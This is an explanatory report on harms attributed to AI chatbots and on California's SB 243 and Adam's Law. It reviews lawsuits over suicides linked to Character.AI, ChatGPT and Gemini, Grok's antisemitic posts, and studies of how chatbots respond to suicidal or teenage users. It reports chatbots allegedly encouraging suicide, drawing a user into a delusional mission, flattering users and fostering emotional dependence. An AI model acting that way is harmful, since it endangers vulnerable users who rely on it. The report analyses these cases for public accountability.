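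OpenAI argues that ChatGPT repeatedly told Adam to seek help, so it also matters what a chatbot does after a user ignores that advice. Nepal, Heo and colleagues (2026), in *What do AI chatbots do after users decline therapeutic redirection*, tested this on 17 chatbots from eight companies in September 2026. A scripted user disclosed suicidal thoughts and then declined help up to ten times. All 17 chatbots recommended outside help at first, nearly always in the first reply, but they differed widely in how long they kept recommending it. Gemini 3.7 Flash continued through an average of 9.94 refusals, compared with 0.01 for Claude Opus 5.5.

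Claude, the safest model in the Singapore test, comes last here, although the Claude models kept asking whether the user was safe. Nobody knows how much persistence is best, so a low score isn't clearly a failure. It is more worrying that the chatbots that gave up sooner also presented themselves more often as the user's support, which is close to what the Raines allege about ChatGPT. In all five product lines with two versions to compare, the newer one gave up sooner.

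*SAFE-Teen* (Mock, Chen and colleagues, November 2026), the most recent large test, simulated 32,555 conversations between 18 chatbots and users aged 13 to 17, and graded them on 22 criteria developed with clinicians. Failure rates ranged from 14% for OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol to 62.4% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. These rates are somewhat pessimistic, because a chatbot failed a criterion if it went wrong in any version of a scenario.

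Mock and colleagues then repeated the test with an added system prompt that gave the user's age range and told the chatbot to put safety first and discourage dependence. Failures on emotional dependence fell from 54% to 15%. A fault common to the industry can therefore still be easy for each company to reduce, and a company that omits such an instruction can't excuse itself by pointing out that its competitors omit it too. However, the chatbots failed to respond to indirect signs of suicide risk in 52% of relevant cases, with or without the instruction.

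### Meta's rules and the suit over Gemini

In August 2025 Reuters reported on an internal Meta document, more than 200 pages long, that set out what the company's chatbots were allowed to do. One passage allowed a chatbot to "engage a child in conversations that are romantic or sensual". Meta's legal, policy and engineering staff had approved the rules. The company confirmed that the document was genuine, called such passages erroneous and removed them after Reuters asked about them.

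Meta's document is better evidence than a complaint in one way, because Meta admitted it was real. Garcia had accused Character.AI of letting its characters groom her son, and Meta, a much larger company, had written that romantic talk with children was acceptable. But a document about what chatbots may do isn't evidence of how often they did it, or whether any child came to harm.

The death blamed on Google's Gemini is closer to those blamed on Character.AI and OpenAI. Jonathan Gavalas started using Gemini in 2025 for help with writing and shopping, according to SiliconANGLE's *Google responds to lawsuit alleging Gemini coached a man to kill himself* (2026). When Google introduced a voice version, he told the chatbot, "You're way too real." He died by suicide that October, and his father, Joel, sued Google in federal court in San Jose on March 4, 2026.

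The complaint alleges that Gemini drew Gavalas into a delusion in which he had to rescue his sentient "AI wife". It also alleges that Gemini guided him on a mission to stage a "catastrophic accident" near Miami International Airport (O'Brien, 2026). His father attributes this to the product's design, claiming that Google built Gemini to "maximize engagement through emotional dependency" (Jones, 2026, *A new lawsuit claims Gemini assisted in suicide*).

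Google replied that Gemini had identified itself as AI and repeatedly directed Gavalas to crisis hotlines, according to Particle.news' *Wrongful-Death Suit Says Google's Gemini Coached Suicide and Urged 'Mass-Casualty' Mission*. OpenAI gave almost the same answer to the Raines. If both companies are right, their products had the same safeguard, and in both cases the conversation continued after the referrals. Gavalas was an adult, so parental controls and age checks would not have helped him.

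### Why the products resemble one another

A language model keeps nothing from one conversation to the next. To give it a memory, a company stores notes about the user and adds them to the model's input. By the end of 2025 ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude, Grok and Meta AI all offered some version of this. Memory lets a chatbot refer to last month's quarrel with a parent, which makes it a more convincing confidant. It could also make the chatbot safer by helping it connect signs of distress from separate conversations.

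Human-like manners are equally common. Character.AI gives its chatbots names and histories, but general assistants also write in the first person, express sympathy and may speak in a natural voice. Gavalas's remark about Gemini suggests how strongly these manners can affect users even in a product not sold as a companion.

Agreeable replies come largely from the way companies train their models. People compare or rate possible replies, and the company adjusts the model to produce more of the kind they prefer. People tend to prefer replies that agree with them, so the model learns to agree. Peart and colleagues cite a study of 11 widely used models whose replies affirmed users' actions 49% more often than human replies did, including when users described deceiving someone. Most developers train their models similarly, so agreeableness is the clearest case of a shared fault.

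It is less certain that companies deliberately train chatbots to keep people talking, a claim that comes mainly from complaints. OpenAI traced the excessive flattery in the GPT-4o update it withdrew in 2025 partly to a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which measure whether people like a reply rather than how long they stay. Companies have a commercial reason to want loyal users, but every extra message also costs them money, as Character.AI found. The companies' answers to the FTC's inquiry could help settle the question.

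### How Grok compared on antisemitism

The Anti-Defamation League (ADL), an American organization that campaigns against antisemitism, had found bias in other companies' models before Grok praised Hitler. ADL's *Generating Hate*, published in March 2025, tested how far GPT, Claude, Gemini and Llama agreed with 86 statements, many of them about Jews or Israel. All four gave some biased answers, and Meta's Llama did worst. Every model except GPT did worse on a statement that "the Jews" were behind the September 11 attacks than on the same statement about the US government. The researchers did not test Grok. They also made the models choose from four fixed answers, which is quite unlike writing a post, and left refusals out of the averages.

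The ADL included Grok in a broader comparison between August and October 2025, soon after the incident. ADL's *Six Leading AI Models Show Varied Ability to Detect and Counter Antisemitism* (2026) describes more than 25,000 exchanges, which included long conversations, images and documents to summarize. JNS's *'Early enough' to stop artificial intelligence from having social media's Jew-hatred problem* gives the scores out of 100:

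| Model family | ADL score, August–October 2025 |
|---|---|
| Claude | 80 |
| ChatGPT | 57 |
| DeepSeek | 50 |
| Gemini | 49 |
| Llama | 31 |
| Grok | 21 |

Grok came last by ten points, but its results were uneven. Gizmodo's *The CEO of the ADL Said Elon Musk Is the 'Henry Ford* reports that it did very well on survey questions about Jews but scored zero on 5 of the 15 tests. A model can reject a slur when asked its opinion and still write propaganda when given a hateful article to work from. The July posts fit this pattern, since Grok was replying to other people's posts.

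The scores combine results on prejudice against Jews, hostility to Zionism and other extremism, and people disagree about how far the first two overlap. A model also lost points for failing to challenge a hateful claim, which is much less serious than inventing one. The companies have since replaced the models the ADL tested.

Newer evidence suggests that the underlying problem remains widespread. In March 2026 the ADL put eight prompts in English and Persian to ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Grok, and all four were worse at rejecting antisemitic claims in Persian than in English, according to The Jerusalem Post's *ADL*. *AI regurgitates antisemitic tropes reflecting human bias, study finds* (Jeffay, 2026) describes Israeli research in which popular chatbots tended to associate Jews with privilege and dominance, and less with warmth. Neither result shows that ChatGPT or Claude would have called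 itself "MechaHitler" on a public network, as Grok did.

### What lawsuits and scripted tests leave out

The number of lawsuits against a company is a poor measure of how dangerous its product is. Character.AI had about 20 million users a month in 2024, a small fraction of ChatGPT's audience, so ChatGPT could attract more suits even if it were far safer for each user. Families are also more likely to sue when they can find the conversations, lawyers already have a similar case, and the company can pay. Peart and colleagues list suits over deaths and delusions against OpenAI, Google and Character.AI, but none against xAI, even though Grok 4.3 did nearly as badly as Character.AI in the Singapore test.

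Scripted tests avoid that problem but have others. A simulated teenager doesn't get tired, hide things for weeks or come back at three in the morning. The longest conversations in these tests ran to a few dozen messages, far fewer than Adam and ChatGPT allegedly exchanged in a single day. Peart and colleagues, Nepal and colleagues, and Mock and colleagues all tested the models through APIs, where Cantor and colleagues found weaker protection than in the consumer products. The failure rates they found may therefore be too high for the official apps but about right for small apps built on the same models.

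### Whether chatbots cause suicidal thinking

All of these tests grade replies rather than measure how they affect the people who read them, and there is little research on those effects. In a Mental Health UK survey of 2,000 adults in late 2025, cited by Peart and colleagues, 37% had used a chatbot for their mental health. Of these, 9% said it had triggered thoughts of self-harm or suicide, and 20% said it had helped them avoid a possible crisis. Neither figure establishes an effect, because people can't reliably judge what would have happened without the chatbot. But together they suggest that the average effect could be small, or even beneficial, while some users come to serious harm.

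Distress may lead to chatbot use as well as result from it, which complicates studies that follow people over time. In a four-week trial with 981 participants, those who used a chatbot more each day were lonelier and socialized less. The researchers randomly assigned people to different kinds of chatbot and conversation, but participants largely chose how much to use it, so some may have used it more because they were already lonely.

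The evidence for dependence is stronger. In a three-week experiment with 1,364 American adults, researchers randomly assigned some participants to a deliberately flattering assistant. By the end, these participants were nearly as inclined to ask it for personal advice as to ask close friends and family. This design can show that flattery changes whom people turn to, but the result doesn't show that flattery makes anyone suicidal.

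It would be unethical to expose suicidal teenagers to a harmful chatbot as an experiment, but companies have created natural experiments by changing their products. For example, Character.AI banned open-ended chat for minors, and OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o. Researchers with access to usage and health records could compare heavy users before and after these changes, although they would need a very large group because suicide is rare.

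The evidence so far is consistent with chatbots causing some suicidal thinking, but also with chatbots mostly attracting people who already have such thoughts and then responding badly. Those bad responses would still be a fault, because a better reply might have led someone to seek help.

### The verdict on each incident

Other companion apps probably shared Character.AI's fault, and Character.AI could probably have avoided it. Replika did nearly as badly in 2026, which suggests that the problem comes from the type of product, though two apps are a small sample. The much lower rates for GPT-5.5 and Claude suggest that Character.AI could have done better, but they don't show what was technically possible when Sewell Setzer used the app in 2023 and early 2024.

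Most of the weaknesses that the Raines blame on OpenAI seem to be shared. Other developers' models also flatter users and miss distress in long conversations, and the Gavalas family makes similar allegations about Gemini. The alleged decision to drop the rule that ChatGPT must refuse questions about self-harm may be peculiar to OpenAI. If the Raines prove this at trial, OpenAI will be answerable for that decision as well as for the shared weaknesses.

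xAI's own changes to Grok's instructions set off the antisemitic posts, and the company let the results appear on a public network without checking them first. Other companies' models may be capable of similar material, but Grok was the worst at resisting it in the ADL's comparison.

The evidence that a fault was peculiar to one firm is strongest for Grok's sexualised images, though it is circumstantial because none of these tests covered image editing. The technology was not unique to xAI, since specialist nudification apps already existed, but xAI put it into a general chatbot on a large social network. xAI later managed to limit the images on X quickly, which suggests that the earlier lack of limits was a choice.

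## California's companion-chatbot laws: SB 243 and Adam's Law

When several companies share a fault, a rule should cover all of them, and California has passed two such laws. Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 243 in October 2025 and SB 1119, named Adam's Law after Adam Raine, in September 2026. SB 243 requires little more than notices, a plan for suicidal users and an annual report. Adam's Law regulates in detail how a chatbot may treat children, but most of it does not apply until July 2027.

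### What SB 243 requires

The enacted text, the California Legislature's *Companion chatbots* (2025), applies to any AI system that can meet a user's social needs, for example by keeping up a relationship over several conversations. It exempts video-game bots only if they stick to the game and cannot discuss mental health, self-harm or sexually explicit conduct. The exemption for voice-activated speakers does not cover those whose replies are likely to stir the user's emotions.

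An operator must tell users that the chatbot is AI if a reasonable person would otherwise take it for a human, and must warn them that companion chatbots may not suit some minors. It may run the chatbot only if it maintains a protocol for preventing content about suicide and self-harm, and it must publish details of that protocol. When a user expresses suicidal thoughts, the operator must refer them to a crisis service.

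The referral is the only step in the protocol that the statute specifies. By OpenAI's account, ChatGPT was taking that step with Adam before the law existed, so a court would have to decide what else an adequate protocol contains. The law requires a plan for preventing content about suicide, but it does not penalize every failure of the plan. It therefore does less than Megan Garcia described after the signing, when she said that a companion chatbot would no longer be able to speak to a child about suicide.

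Three further duties apply only to users the operator knows are minors, so they don't cover a minor whose age the operator never learns. The operator must tell these users they are talking to AI, remind them at least every three hours to take a break, and take reasonable measures to prevent the chatbot from producing sexually explicit images or telling them to engage in sexual conduct.

From July 1, 2027, operators must also report annually to the state's Office of Suicide Prevention, which will publish the data. They must describe their protocols and state how many crisis referrals they issued in the previous calendar year. The figures will be a poor way to compare companies, because a high number could mean that a company's users are more distressed or that its software is better at detecting distress.

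SB 243 does not specifically authorize any agency to enforce it. Anyone who suffers "injury in fact" from a violation can sue for a court order, attorney's fees and the greater of actual damages or $1,000 per violation. Public prosecutors can probably also use California's Unfair Competition Law to enforce it. SB 243 could add little to the suits over the deaths of Sewell Setzer, Adam Raine and Jonathan Gavalas, because all three died before it took effect on January 1, 2026.

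Newsom signed several related bills that autumn, according to *Governor Newsom signs bills to further strengthen California’s leadership in protecting children* (Office of Governor Gavin Newsom, 2025). One stops companies that develop or use AI from escaping liability by arguing that the technology acted autonomously. Another prohibits chatbots from presenting themselves as health professionals. Pennsylvania sued Character Technologies over such conduct.

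### How the bill lost its stronger provisions

State senator Steve Padilla, a Democrat from San Diego, introduced SB 243 in January 2025, three months after Garcia sued. In April, referring to Sewell Setzer, he told the Senate Judiciary Committee that a Florida teenager's death had shown how dangerous companion chatbots could be for children. Garcia appeared with him at a press conference and testified at several hearings, according to his office's *First-in-the-Nation AI Chatbot Safeguards Signed into Law*.

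The Raines sued OpenAI on August 26, near the end of the legislative session. The next day, Padilla told Adam's story in a letter to his fellow legislators and compared Adam's use of ChatGPT to conversations with companion chatbots (Office of Senator Steve Padilla, 2025). The comparison mattered because the bill's earlier publicity had concerned Character.AI, and legislators might have assumed that a homework assistant was a different kind of product.

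By then the bill was about to become much weaker. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Companion chatbots* (2025) describes the version of that spring, which differed from the final law in these respects:

| Subject | Spring 2025 version | Law as signed |
|---|---|---|
| Tactics to increase use | Operators had to take reasonable steps against unpredictable rewards and against encouraging more use | No rule |
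| Reminders that the chatbot is AI | For every user, at the start and every three hours | Every three hours, for known minors only |
| Independent audits | Regular | None |
| Annual report | How often users showed suicidal thoughts, and how often the chatbot raised the subject | How many referrals the operator issued, and what protocols it has |
| Exempt products | Customer-service bots | Also office tools, some video-game bots and some voice assistants |

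The change to the annual report removed the most revealing figure, the number of times a chatbot brought up suicide. That figure would have measured the product's behavior, whereas a count of referrals mostly measures what users say.

Legislators made several of these cuts on September 4, nine days after the Raines sued. The Office of Senate Floor Analyses told senators in *Companion chatbots* (2025) that the Assembly's amendments "significantly narrow the requirements". On September 7 the advocacy group Tech Oversight California withdrew its support. Haworth (2025) gave four reasons in *SB 243 Remove Support*: weaker protections that depended on "actual knowledge" of a child's age, exemptions for video games and smart speakers, the loss of audits, and the delay in reporting until 2027.

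Common Sense Media, a nonprofit that campaigns on children's use of technology, withdrew its support too. It had endorsed the bill that February, praising its transparency, its limits on manipulative engagement tactics and its requirement to report harm (Common Sense Media, 2025), but amendments had since dropped the limits and reduced the reporting. The group also withdrew because it was sponsoring a stricter bill, AB 1064, and didn't want Newsom to treat SB 243 as an adequate substitute. *Inside the Lobbying Frenzy Over California's AI Companion Bills* (Lima-Strong, 2025) reports that California's pediatricians withdrew as well, warning that the bill could lead parents to believe their children were protected when they were not.

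Several technology trade groups that had opposed both bills, by contrast, came to prefer SB 243 once it was narrower. Two people briefed on the talks told Lima-Strong that legislators had consulted Newsom's office on the amendments. Padilla defended the compromise by pointing out that a bill protects nobody unless it passes and the governor signs it.

The Assembly passed SB 243 by 59 votes to 1 on September 10, and the Senate approved the amended version by 33 to 3 the next day. The Senate had already passed a stronger version by 28 to 5 in June, so the later cuts seem more likely to reflect what Newsom and the trade groups would accept than a shortage of Senate votes. Publicity about two deaths helped the bill pass, but legislators still weakened it in its last weeks.

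### The stricter bill that Newsom vetoed

Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan's AB 1064 would have barred companies from offering a companion chatbot to anyone under 18 unless the chatbot was "not foreseeably capable" of certain harmful behavior. Such behavior included encouraging self-harm, violence or disordered eating, providing mental health therapy without professional supervision, engaging in sexually explicit conversation, and putting validation of the child's beliefs ahead of facts or safety.

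Under this condition, a company that took every reasonable precaution would still have broken the law if its chatbot could foreseeably fail. Even the safest models in the Singapore test, released months after the veto, sometimes gave harmful replies. On a strict reading, no general chatbot on the market could legally have remained available to teenagers.

In his veto message, published in the California Legislature's *Governor's Veto* (2025), Newsom objected mainly that the bill's broad restrictions might "unintentionally lead to a total ban" on minors' use of these products. He argued that teenagers need to learn to use AI safely, and promised to work with the legislature on another bill in 2026. Bauer-Kahan had said the bill demanded products that are safe by design. A court might have read "foreseeably" generously enough for a company to meet that demand, but the company would have had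 to take the risk before finding out.

The trade groups similarly argued that the ban would cover general-purpose AI, and that nobody could reliably say when a chatbot was favoring a child's beliefs over the facts. The CCIA (2025), which represents computer and communications companies, added that 16- and 17-year-olds have substantial free-speech rights, and noted that California had lost a First Amendment case over its ban on selling violent video games to minors.

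The opposition was also well funded. The trade groups Chamber of Progress and TechNet each reported spending nearly $200,000 on lobbying in California in the first half of 2025, though this covered many bills. The American Innovators Network, a coalition of start-ups, spent more than $50,000 on political advertisements in the state over three months, and more than two dozen of the ads targeted AB 1064. Andreessen Horowitz, an investor in Character.AI, was one of the two firms leading the coalition. The lobbying doesn't make the objections wrong, and the one about a total ban was sound.

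### The ballot measure

California voters can pass laws directly, and after the veto both Common Sense Media and OpenAI prepared ballot measures on children and chatbots. KQED's *OpenAI and Common Sense Media Partner on New Kids AI Safety Ballot* reported that OpenAI's lobbyists had opposed AB 1064. CalMatters (2026) reported that OpenAI's proposal mostly repeated existing law, while Common Sense Media's would have banned some AI systems for children. Under both proposals, the measure with more votes would prevail.

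On January 9, 2026, the two organizations merged their proposals into the Parents & Kids Safe AI Act. The measure required companies to estimate users' ages, gave parents more control, and prohibited advertising aimed at children. According to Common Sense Media (2026), it also prohibited manipulation through emotional dependency or simulated romance.

A coalition of other advocates, including the privacy group EPIC (2026), argued that the protections were too narrow, that the measure limited families' ability to sue, and that a company facing lawsuits over teenagers' suicides should not write the rules. A critic quoted by LAist added that legislators would have needed a two-thirds vote to change the measure later. They can amend an ordinary statute by simple majority, which is a serious advantage when the products change every few months.

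OpenAI decided not to go ahead with the ballot measure, according to a February 12 statement from Fairplay (2026), a children's advocacy group. In March, the coalition still wanted a formal withdrawal. The measure nevertheless influenced the law that followed. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *Companion chatbots* (2026) says that SB 1119 sought to build on the measure's framework of age checks, risk assessments, content restrictions and audits. The critics got a public legislative process instead of a ballot campaign, but SB 1119 kept much of the measure's structure.

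### How Adam's Law works

Padilla, Bauer-Kahan and Assemblymember Buffy Wicks wrote SB 1119. The Senate passed it 39 to 0 and the Assembly 64 to 4, according to the Office of Senator Steve Padilla's *A Victory for Children*. The enacted text keeps SB 243's definition of a companion chatbot but replaces SB 243's three duties to users the operator knows are minors with a much longer list (CalMatters, 2026).

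An operator must first determine each user's age or else give everyone the protections meant for children. For apps, the main evidence will be a signal from the user's phone or computer. Another California law requires operating systems to ask for the user's age when someone sets up an account and to pass on an age bracket, such as 13 to 15, without identifying the person. *Adam's Law* (Eichen and Leong, 2026) explains that the law treats a company that receives this signal as knowing the user's age range. The company can then no longer avoid its duties by not asking, as Tech Oversight complained companies could under SB 243.

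The signal will often be missing when someone opens a chatbot in a web browser. The operator must then reasonably determine that the user is not a minor, which is the standard in California's social media law. Draft regulations under that law would accept an identity document, an age estimate from a face scan, or a cryptographic proof that reveals only whether the person is a minor. They would reject a birth date that the user types in, the method Character.AI once relied on.

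Before releasing a new or substantially changed chatbot, an operator that admits children must assess its risks to them and take reasonable steps to reduce them. The assessment covers physical or financial harm, severe psychological harm, serious invasions of privacy and unlawful discrimination. The operator must cite the public tests and research it consulted, and if it relied on public tests alone, it must explain why. This rule would help only if the assessments are demanding, and the statute does not require tests to include long conversations, which the Raines allege were missing from OpenAI's testing.

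The operator must also take "reasonable measures" to prevent 14 kinds of behavior towards children. Several come directly from the allegations against Character.AI and OpenAI. The chatbot must not:

- encourage self-harm, suicidal thoughts, drug or alcohol use, or disordered eating
- discourage a child from telling a suitable adult about a health or safety problem
- express or simulate romantic interest
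- claim to be human, conscious or capable of emotion
- encourage a child to rely on it for emotional support, or claim a special understanding of the child
- flatter a child excessively.

Adam's Law differs from AB 1064, the vetoed bill, mainly in the words "reasonable measures." AB 1064 would have barred children from any chatbot that was foreseeably capable of harm. Under Adam's Law, an operator that took reasonable precautions does not break the law if its chatbot gives a harmful reply, so companies can keep offering imperfect products to teenagers. But a family has to prove that the precautions were inadequate, which usually requires expert witnesses and access to the company's internal records.

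The time limits in Adam's Law are stricter than anything in SB 243. By default, a child can chat for one hour at a stretch and two hours a day across all of one operator's chatbots. Push notifications and long-term memory are also off by default. Only a parent whose account is linked to the child's can change these settings. Adam allegedly exchanged more messages with ChatGPT each day than would easily fit into two hours. However, the limits apply to each operator separately, so a teenager who reaches them on ChatGPT can continue on Gemini.

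The memory rule has an exception that lets an operator turn memory on by default for 16- and 17-year-olds if it has effective controls to keep its safeguards from weakening, for example by stopping the chatbot from returning to subjects that are risky for the user. Adam was in that age group, and his parents blame ChatGPT's memory, so the rule's protection for teenagers like him depends largely on whether those controls work.

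### What parents will and will not learn

News reports and the legislators who wrote the bill have overstated its requirement to alert parents. *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media* (Lecher, 2026) reported that operators must alert parents when a chatbot detects a threat of self-harm. Under the statute, an operator that decides there is a credible and imminent threat must either notify a parent whose account is linked to the child's or give the child a quick way to reach a crisis line. It can do both, but offering only the crisis line is enough to comply.

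Some children are in danger from their parents, which is a good reason not to make alerts automatic in every case. But the law already excuses an operator from an alert that would risk serious harm to the child, and that exception would have been enough by itself. A June 2026 draft required operators to notify a linked parent by default within 12 hours if the account showed a substantial risk of harm, but legislators replaced that requirement with the present choice.

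The duty to report also depends on the operator judging that a threat exists. If its software missed the danger, as OpenAI's allegedly did on the day Adam died, the operator would have no imminent threat to report, though it might have violated its separate duty to maintain a proper crisis protocol.

If an operator knows that a child has died or seriously harmed themselves because of conversations with its chatbot, it must tell a parent if practicable. It must also keep the relevant conversations for at least three years in a form others can use. This could help parents who, like Garcia, cannot read some of their child's last messages, because a court could order the company to hand over the preserved records.

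When Adam's parents sued OpenAI, they asked the court for several of the same measures that the law provides, including age checks and independent audits. They wanted audits every three months, while the law requires them every two years. The law does not guarantee that parents will learn of their child's suicidal thoughts or require a chatbot to end a dangerous conversation. The Raines still welcomed it as a serious and much-needed step.

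### Audits and the exemption for smaller companies

An independent auditor must check each operator's compliance by January 1, 2029, and every two years after that. The auditor signs the report under penalty of perjury. The operator sends a summary to the state attorney general and posts a shorter one on its website. The full report stays confidential; the attorney general can request it only "for cause", and the operator may first remove trade secrets. The June draft was stricter. It required annual audits and full reports to the attorney general, and it gave researchers a way to study anonymized results.

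Operators with less than $500 million in annual revenue need no audit until 2032. This is reasonable for a small start-up, because an audit could cost more than the company earns. But the exemption depends on revenue rather than on the danger a product poses to a child, so it also covers most specialist companion apps. Character Technologies would almost certainly have qualified. Character.AI and Replika did far worse than ChatGPT in the Singapore test, yet OpenAI is the company that will need an auditor in 2029.

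Smaller companies still have all the other duties. Each operator that admits children must give the public a way to report risks to children, and the attorney general must set up a separate complaints system. Legislators dropped a requirement that people be able to read each other's reports to an operator, so a parent may not find out that others have already complained about the same fault.

The duties begin at different times:

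| Date | What begins |
|---|---|
| January 1, 2027 | Age determination |
| July 1, 2027 | Risk assessments, limits on chatbot behavior, time limits, crisis protocol, preservation of records and advertising limits |
| January 1, 2028 | The attorney general's complaints system |
| January 1, 2029 | First audits |
| January 1, 2032 | Audits for companies with revenue under $500 million |

Adam's Law deletes SB 243's duties to known minors and sets no later date for the deletion, so those duties seem to end on January 1, 2027, six months before their replacements begin. During this gap, the crisis protocol for all users would continue, but no California statute would require the three-hour reminders. Legislators could easily have avoided the gap, though companies are unlikely to remove a feature they must soon replace with something stricter.

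### Who can sue under Adam's Law

Public prosecutors can seek up to $5,000 per affected child for each negligent violation and $15,000 for each intentional one. Only the attorney general can also seek an injunction. Prosecutors can seek these penalties even if no child has been harmed, and the total could be large for a company with millions of young users.

Families have narrower rights to sue. A child who suffers actual harm, or a parent acting for the child, can sue over violations of the rules on the crisis protocol, default settings, notices and safeguards, and the 14 kinds of behavior. They can't sue over a missing risk assessment or audit, or over the misuse of a child's data. A purely financial loss must exceed $1,000, and emotional harm must amount to serious distress. The law sets no minimum award, and legislators removed the punitive damages that the June draft allowed.

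EPIC's coalition had criticized the ballot measure for limiting families' ability to sue, and the same criticism applies to parts of the final law. But Adam's Law leaves other remedies in place, including wrongful-death and product liability claims. A company's failure to meet a statutory duty could help show that it was negligent.

### Why OpenAI supported it

In 2025 OpenAI wanted Congress to stop states from passing their own AI laws. A year later it negotiated over a California bill and then asked Newsom to sign it. In its letter, *Senate Bill 1119* (2026), OpenAI praised the bill for combining safeguards with continued access for teenagers. O'Leary (2026), in *OpenAI supports California's bill to advance youth AI safety*, presented the bill as a chance for the state to set a standard while the federal government failed to act.

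OpenAI had practical reasons for the change. It had launched ChatGPT for Teens that same month and told Newsom that the product already had many of the features the bill required. Complying would therefore be easier for OpenAI than for competitors that still had to add those features. The bill also protected OpenAI from a stricter law like AB 1064, which could have cut teenagers off from ChatGPT altogether.

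OpenAI also got some of what it wanted in the negotiations. The June draft put chatbots in an "ephemeral mode" for children, which deleted conversations within 48 hours unless a parent agreed to longer storage. The final law omits this mode and includes the exception for older teenagers' memory. In its letter, OpenAI called memory integral to its product for teenagers and said that policymakers had sought to preserve responsible uses of it. The letter doesn't prove that OpenAI brought about the change.

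The talks were sometimes tense, according to *California's new 'Adam's Law' on chatbots shows OpenAI's strategy shift* (Forlini, 2026). Gizmodo's *Sam Altman Tried to Lobby Gavin Newsom Before Kids’ AI Chatbot Safety* reported that Altman tried to speak to Newsom about the legislation shortly before it passed. An OpenAI spokesperson told Forlini that Amazon, Anthropic, Google and Meta were equally involved. If so, OpenAI, which people blamed for Adam's death, was one of at least five companies that helped to shape the law named after him.

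Forlini also reports that Anthropic negotiated an exemption from the law because it doesn't allow users under 18. The law does exempt any company with that policy, but only partly, since the company must still determine users' ages and publish an explanation of how it does so. The exemption gives companies a reason to exclude teenagers, which would make some teenagers safer and deprive others of a useful tool. Newsom had vetoed AB 1064 to avoid excluding teenagers, although Adam's Law leaves that decision to each company.

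### The remaining objections

A coalition led by the California Chamber of Commerce opposed the June draft unless legislators made it less prescriptive. TechNet complained that the draft overlapped with SB 243, and the American Innovators Network said the costs would fall disproportionately on start-ups. The final version addresses some of these objections by deleting SB 243's duties to minors, letting a company use one risk assessment for several similar chatbots, and delaying audits for smaller companies. But a two-person start-up must still test its interface with children and parents every two years, which is a much heavier burden for it than for OpenAI.

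Oakland Privacy and the Children's Advocacy Institute wanted a stronger bill and offered support only if legislators amended it. A teachers' union asked for a clear ban on programming chatbots to simulate friendship with children. The final law prohibits simulated romance and encouragement of emotional reliance, but it does not ban simulated friendship itself. A chatbot that remembers a child's birthday and asks about a sick dog may be hard to classify as permitted or prohibited.

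Age checks also reduce adults' privacy, because some will have to scan their faces or show an identity document to prove they are not children. The age signal reduces this problem because it contains only an age bracket. A company can also avoid checks by treating every user as a child, but few will want to limit paying adults to two hours a day.

The most serious legal objection is based on the First Amendment. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, argued that SB 243's requirement to have a protocol about suicide regulates speech by its content. A court would then apply strict scrutiny, which requires the state to show a compelling interest and a narrowly written rule. The group accepted that preventing suicide was probably a compelling interest but considered the word "protocol" too vague. It also objected to the bill's limits on engagement tactics, which legislators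 later removed. Adam's Law is more vulnerable to this argument because it lists things a chatbot should not say.

The Assembly committee's staff replied that the First Amendment protects people, and that a language model's output is not a message its developers chose in advance. They cited a 2024 opinion in which Justice Amy Coney Barrett suggested that constitutional protection may weaken as software makes more of the decisions. They also relied on Judge Conway's order in Garcia's case, but she had only declined, at an early stage of the case, to treat the output as speech. The staff's own sources include the opposite possibility, that a model's replies may express its developers' views when the developers carefully shape them.

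According to the committee, Adam's Law mainly targets content that an adult could be held liable for saying to a child. This argument is persuasive for sexual conversation and encouragement of self-harm, but not for excessive flattery, since an adult who overpraises a child's poem has done nothing unlawful. If a court strikes down the limit on flattery, the rest of the law can survive because it states that its provisions are severable.

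### What eighty missed reminders would cost

Suppose in 2026 a 15-year-old talks to a chatbot for a little over six hours without a break on each of 40 days. The operator knows her age but never shows the reminder that SB 243 requires every three hours, so it omits two reminders a day, or 80 in all. If each omission is a separate violation, the minimum award is 80 × $1,000 = $80,000, plus attorney's fees. If she can prove greater actual damages, she receives those instead of the $80,000.

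The statute doesn't define a violation, so that reading is unsettled. The law requires a notification "at least every three hours", which supports the reading because it suggests a new duty each time. But the law also requires the operator to provide the notification "by default", so the company could argue that it failed to switch on one setting and committed a single violation worth $1,000. A judge could also count one violation per day and award $40,000.

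She would also have to show that the missing reminders caused her an injury. A lost night's sleep might be enough, since the statute doesn't say how serious the injury must be. The company would reply that a teenager who chats for six hours would have dismissed the reminders and kept chatting.

Bass, Berry & Sims warned companies that many small claims could be combined into one case, but it described the damages as up to $1,000 per violation, when $1,000 is the minimum. How violations are counted could affect how carefully companies test their reminders. With 1,000 teenagers in the same position, the minimum total would be $80 million if every omitted reminder counts, or $1 million if each user has one claim.

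The same conduct in late 2027 would fall under Adam's Law. Six hours of chat would exceed the two-hour limit on each of the 40 days, unless a parent had changed the limit. If each day counted as a violation, a prosecutor could seek up to $200,000 for negligence or $600,000 for intentional conduct. The girl could recover only for harm she could prove, and emotional harm would have to be serious. Adam's Law gives children stronger protections than SB 243 but makes it harder for a mildly harmed child to recover money.

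### Four products and the July 2025 posts

Both laws use the same definition of a companion chatbot, but Adam's Law imposes most of its duties only on operators that admit children.

| Product | Is it a companion chatbot? | Duties under Adam's Law |
|---|---|---|
| A Character.AI persona | Yes | Mainly age checks, if the operator excludes children |
| ChatGPT | Almost certainly | All, because OpenAI admits teenagers |
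| Grok's public replies on X | Doubtful | All, if the definition covers them and children can use them |
| A companion character in the Grok app | Yes | All if children can use it, otherwise mainly age checks |

A Character.AI persona plainly fits the definition of a companion chatbot, but it is less clear whether the full duties apply. Minors could still make stories with the characters after Character.AI banned them from open-ended chat. If those features count as a companion chatbot, the operator does let children use one, and the full duties would apply. A new owner that reopened ordinary chat to teenagers would certainly take on every duty, even if the bankruptcy sale didn't require it.

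The office-work exemption is unlikely to cover ChatGPT, since people also use it for companionship. The Assembly committee named ChatGPT and Gemini as general-purpose products that can be companion chatbots, and Eichen and Leong also expect the law to cover some general-purpose assistants. OpenAI would have trouble arguing that ChatGPT is exempt after telling Newsom how well ChatGPT for Teens matched the bill.

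Whether the definition covers Grok on X depends on what counts as the system. The account answers strangers in public threads, usually for a few exchanges, and hardly sustains a relationship with any of them, so taken alone it falls outside the definition. But the definition depends on what a system is capable of, and Grok's own app can remember a user and talk for hours. If a court treated the app and the account as one system, the definition would cover the public replies too. An animated companion character in the app is covered either way, because xAI designed it to keep people company.

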